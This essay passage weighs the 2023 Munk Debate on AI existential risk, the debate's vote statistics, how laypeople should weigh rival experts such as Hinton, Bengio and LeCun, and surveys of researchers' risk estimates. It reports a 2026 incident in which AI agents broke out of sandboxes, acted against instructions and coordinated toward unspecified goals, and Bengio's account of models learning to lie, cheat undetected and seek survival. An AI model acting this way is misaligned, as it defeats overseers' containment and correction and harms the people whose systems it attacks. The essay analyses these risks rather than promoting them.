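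All four speakers also drifted from debating whether the danger exists to debating what governments should do about it. Mitchell went further and called talk of extinction a distraction from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replies that this assumes what she was there to prove, since any attention to a negligible risk is wasted, but a risk above 10% deserves attention even alongside other serious problems.

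Apart from these confusions, Byrnes and LeCun disagree mainly about a technical question. LeCun thinks he knows, in broad outline, how to build a human-level AI that obeys. Byrnes thinks the same design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests "with callous disregard for humanity", for reasons he explains in a separate essay. If Byrnes is right, several of LeCun's other arguments fail. For instance, good people can't use powerful, obedient AI to stop bad people if nobody knows how to make powerful AI obey.

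If LeCun is right, Bengio's subgoal argument is much weaker, because a system built this way would seek control only within limits its designers had set. Bengio could still worry about misuse, and about companies that use some other design because it is cheaper or ready sooner. Nobody in the hall could settle the technical question that night, because LeCun had not built the system.

### The vote

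Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% still agreed with the resolution, which Bengio supported, and 36% disagreed. The team that shifts opinion its way wins a Munk Debate, whichever side has the majority, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell by a swing of 3 percentage points.

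The phone voting system failed during the second vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands instead. He could not see a clear winner, called it a draw for the time being, and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. The first result to circulate was 61% to 39%, which would have been a swing of 6 points. Von Wendt discussed that figure in his essay, and a commenter later pointed out that the organisers had updated the result to 64% to 36%.

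A swing of 3 points could be luck. Suppose that 1,000 people picked at random had voted each time. The standard error of a percentage measures how far it typically strays from the true value by chance. For a share p among n voters, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.5 points for each vote. The standard error of the difference between the two votes is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.1 points. A 3-point gap is then about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously. If opinion had not moved at all, chance would still produce a gap at least that big about one time in six.

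The real vote was less reliable than this example. Nobody has said how many people returned the emailed ballot, and those who did were not a random sample of the audience. If half of the original "yes" voters and 57% of the original "no" voters had replied, the result would have been 64% to 36% even if nobody had changed their mind. People who buy tickets to a debate about AI are not a random sample of the public either.

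The vote totals show a net shift of 3 percentage points from yes to no, but not how many people changed their minds. Perhaps 3% of the audience moved from yes to no and nobody moved the other way, or 15% moved from yes to no and 12% from no to yes. The totals therefore don't establish what Munk Debates (2023) announced afterwards, that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions.

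Even a real shift of this size would be weak evidence of who argued better. One commenter on von Wendt's essay suggested that people without a strong opinion tend to move towards the middle when they hear two equally clever-sounding groups disagree. Two thirds were in favour at the start, so a move towards the middle would count as a win for LeCun and Mitchell whatever they had said. The vote therefore gives no good reason to think either Bengio or LeCun persuaded the audience.

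### The same argument in 2026

Three years later there were real incidents to argue about, above all the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents. Bengio called such incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI in a September article for *Time*, *AI Is at a Turning Point*. Two days later he offered an explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

He writes that AI models first learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing their own goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The finished system acts as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, including goals that nobody spelled out, such as pleasing the people who rate its answers. Survival and control then become useful subgoals, as he had argued in Toronto. He presents this explanation as a set of hypotheses, and warns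 that such behaviour could become more severe as the models improve unless companies change how they train them.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents only did what they were asked and that the sandboxes were at fault. Bengio had told the UN Security Council a week earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that agents had acted "against instructions". This contradiction is smaller if the two men mean different instructions, since the agents broke their limits while working on the task they were given. But Bengio also writes that agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's description.

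Like LeCun, Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, blamed weak containment for the incidents and saw no inner drive towards autonomy, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The incidents fit LeCun's 2023 claim that LLMs are unsafe. They fit less well with his assurance that engineers would keep unfinished systems in a sandbox until they behaved, because by his own account the engineers did this badly.

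If LeCun is right, competent security should end such break-outs, but Bengio expects better security to be insufficient. According to Wallstreetcn, he warns that companies' attempts to correct their models may select for AIs that cheat without getting caught. In that case, a fall in known incidents would be hard to interpret. Bengio wants much stronger safeguards, which he compares to nuclear arms controls in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

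LeCun returned to his jet engine comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026, when he spoke against calls to slow AI development. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. He called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will appear overnight. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further) to avoid dangerous answers. That is a milder view of LLMs than the one he took in 2023. It also leaves out the problem raised by the summer's incidents, in which agents did damage through their actions on other people's computers, not through their answers.

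## How much weight does a laureate's opinion deserve?

A layperson who hears Hinton warn about AI and LeCun dismiss the danger lacks the expertise to check either man's claims. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that such a person could use to choose reasonably between rival experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

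### What a layperson can judge in the arguments

Only specialists can check some of what an expert says, such as Hinton's claim that trained neural networks store more knowledge per connection than the brain does. Goldman calls such statements "esoteric". But a layperson can often tell whether a reply meets the argument on the other side. For example, a layperson can see that LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't answer the argument about subgoals, but would need a lot of expertise to judge whether his proposed design would make an AI obey.

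Goldman thinks a listener can also infer how much experts know from the way they argue. An expert who can answer every objection probably knows the subject better than a rival who can't. He warns against trusting speed and polish, which a practised debater can have without knowing much. People who see only a name and a sentence in a headline can't judge how the experts argue, so they have to rely on the other four kinds of evidence.

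### Does skill at building networks carry over?

According to Goldman, a credential shows that other experts approved of a person's methods and beliefs. ACM's judges approved of work on neural networks, so the Turing Award supports a laureate's opinion on existential risk only as far as skill in that work carries over to forecasting how neural networks will affect the world.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on an internet forum, credits the three laureates with decades of knowledge and with backing neural networks when most of their colleagues preferred systems of explicit symbols. But it cautions that the people who now build the leading models know the details better than they do. It adds that the laureates may have been right partly by luck, because they chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, while the networks probably succeed by describing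 data with a very large number of variables at once. A commenter replied that the brain's abilities may come from the same thing, in which case imitating it was a sound method.

The essay adds that the laureates, like nearly everyone, failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. It concludes that they deserve more weight than most sources, but that any one expert deserves less weight on this question than on most others.

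In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) says that experts trespass when they pass judgment in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the claim and found no such effect. Nobody can test claims about human extinction this way, so a laureate's mistake could go uncorrected for much longer.

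Trespassing is harder to spot on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether AI could end humanity is one such question, because the answer depends not only on how networks learn but also on computer security, competition between companies and the behaviour of governments. Hinton trespasses when he predicts that rivalry will defeat any attempt to stop development, and LeCun does so just as much when he predicts that people won't build a machine they find unsafe.

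A trespasser here can only argue that his skills transfer, since it isn't plausible that the other fields have nothing relevant to offer or that evidence from his own field settles the matter. Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, because the same principle applied at both depths. By that standard, Hinton's knowledge should apply well to his point that identical copies of a network can share what they learn, but poorly to predictions of what legislators will do. Even where his skills transfer, he would still need the other field's evidence.

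Experts can reduce the problem by making conditional claims, for example about what a network would do if companies gave it an open-ended goal. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that they also need a good sense of how to defer and to whom. Of the three, Bengio has the most practice at deferring, as chair of the International AI Safety Report.

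### What they predicted

Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because laypeople may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens if they are in the right place. He looks for repeated successes because a single one may be luck.

The laureates' great success was their early bet on neural networks. All three made it, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

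In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is partly fair, since software now helps to read many scans. But he had advised against training radiologists at all, and they also consult with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton understood what networks could learn but misjudged how hospitals would use them, a mistake that is easy to make when a question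 is only partly technical.

In June 2023 LeCun bet that more controllable systems would replace LLMs within five years. The bet runs until June 2028 and looks bad. In November 2026 the study *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* could still draw on 241 LLMs from 33 developers. LeCun told The Hub that the replacements might reason and plan, which he said LLMs could not do, but developers have since trained LLMs to do a good deal of both.

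Bengio has made fewer predictions that can be checked. He said in 2023 that researchers might give models the ability to deliberate within a few years or a few decades. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, so he was right, but with such a wide range he was likely to be.

Hinton overestimated deep learning in radiology, and LeCun has so far underestimated LLMs. Each man's error fits his present view of the risk. But Hinton has also underestimated AI progress, since until shortly before 2023 he thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away. One or two wrong forecasts each are too few to show which man is the better forecaster, and none of these forecasts was about a catastrophe.

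### What each stands to gain

Interests can bias an honest opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of cancer drug research in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

LeCun was working for Facebook when he published his argument in 2019, and he now runs a company that needs investors. Alarm about AI could lead to rules that hurt either business. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Bengio was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant, but his laboratory now depends partly on donors who worry about AI. Hinton had left Google by 2023, and O'Brien reports that he had invested in Cohere, whose head, Aidan Gomez, dismissed fears about AI like Hinton's. If that investment influenced Hinton at all, it should have made him more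 reassuring.

Hinton, then, has the least to gain financially from what he says. Reputation is harder to weigh, since all three have taken public positions that they would find awkward to take back.

### The objection to hero scientists

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whose work on machine translation helped lead to the design behind ChatGPT, thinks the public shouldn't give the laureates so much attention. Cho, whom Bengio once supervised, says he respects all three. In a 2023 interview with VentureBeat, he argued that a forecast about AI combines a guess at how likely each outcome is with a judgment of how bad it would be. Both are partly subjective, so scientists will differ.

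The "hero scientist" story, in which a few great men made AI and therefore know where it is going, troubled him. He said thousands of people or more built the field over decades, and he complained that the open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He had once thought such stories harmless, but now saw them adding force to talk of extinction that was "sucking the air out of the room". At the Senate hearings he had read, nobody offered a concrete proposal on harms AI was already causing, or on benefits such as better health care. He said his authority "is not well-calibrated", so he keeps his own estimate of the risk to himself.

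Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), objected that people listen to some warnings and not others. She told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after the company ousted Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of LLMs before companies turned them into popular products. Mitchell, whom Google later forced out too, called it a privilege that Hinton could skip over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

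Neither objection shows that Hinton is wrong about extinction. Mitchell's shows that press attention is a poor guide to the quality of a warning, since Gebru raised problems with LLMs years earlier and got far less coverage. The stronger of Cho's two points, about calibration, applies equally to LeCun's confidence that nothing will go wrong.

Laypeople can't work out the answer alone, so even those who refuse to follow heroes must defer to someone. Ignoring the field's founders would also discard evidence, since the laureates have studied neural networks for decades and were once right about them when most of their colleagues were wrong. Cho gives a good reason not to treat two people's opinions as settling the question, but no reason to give them less weight than other researchers' opinions. The obvious way to avoid relying on two people is to ask many more.

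### What other researchers think

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the autumn of 2023. In one version of the question, 1,321 people estimated how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

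Hinton's usual estimate of 10% to 20% is therefore ordinary among AI researchers. LeCun's, which Field describes as effectively zero, is far below the median.

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and worried people might have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also means many of the answers were close to first impressions.

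AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the study of 241 LLMs still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark two years later. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) reached 53% more researchers, with a response rate of 4%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could support that policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

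The researchers' forecasts are also unstable. When Grace and colleagues ran a smaller survey in 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The forecasts also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, the answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the probability by a given year, the answers implied a 50% chance 34 years away.

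Field's survey helps to explain why researchers disagree. His respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off. Others saw it as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. LeCun's argument about the off switch fits the tool view, while Hinton expects AI to develop subgoals, as in the agent view, so their disagreement reflects a wider division. Respondents who were less familiar with safety ideas tended to worry less, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Few respondents changed their minds after reading a short passage about AI risk.

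Other eminent researchers disagree. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He said that Hinton believes we have worked out how the brain works and can copy it in silicon, and that no step of this argument is credible. But Hinton argued in 2023 that digital networks may learn differently from brains, and better, so Jordan's criticism only partly applies to his view. Jordan was kinder about Bengio, who he said at least does practical work on safety.

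On the other side, the forum essay lists Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for 2011, among those who take the risk seriously, but gives his opinion less weight because his methods have achieved less than deep learning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

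### Counting opinions that are not independent

A second expert's agreement adds weight only if she is more likely to agree when the first is right than when he is wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The 241 LLMs are a similar case. Their median estimate of the risk was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Developers train such models on much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately.

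Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each warning doubles the odds and each dismissal halves them. Doubling is correct if a laureate is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not. Two independent warnings and a dismissal then raise the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

| What the listener takes into account | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
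|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| Two warnings and a dismissal, all independent | 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 | 18% |
| The two warnings alone | 2 × 2 = 4 | 31% |
| The dismissal alone | ½ | 5% |
| All three, with the two warnings counted as one | 2 × ½ = 1 | 10% |

A campaigner who accurately quotes Hinton and Bengio but leaves out LeCun can raise a listener's estimate from 10% to 31%. An opponent who quotes only LeCun, just as accurately, can lower the same listener's estimate to 5%. An advocate can find two eminent people among thousands of AI researchers to support almost any view, so even a survey with a 15% response rate is better evidence of expert opinion than a list of names.

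How much Bengio's warning adds to Hinton's depends on whether Bengio would have noticed if Hinton were wrong. Bengio called for a pause before Hinton left Google, and has since developed his own account of how training produces unwanted goals. But both men were reacting to the same models in the same months, and both use an argument about subgoals that the researcher Steve Omohundro published in 2008. Bengio's warning is therefore probably only partly independent of Hinton's. If it multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 2, all three opinions together give a probability of about 13%.

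LeCun's dismissal may also deserve a factor closer to 1. He has held the same view since 2019, through ChatGPT and the attack on Hugging Face, and an opinion that would have stayed the same whatever happened is weak evidence about what happened. Hinton changed his mind in 2023, so evidence could change his view then, but he too took the Hugging Face attack as confirmation of what he already believed.
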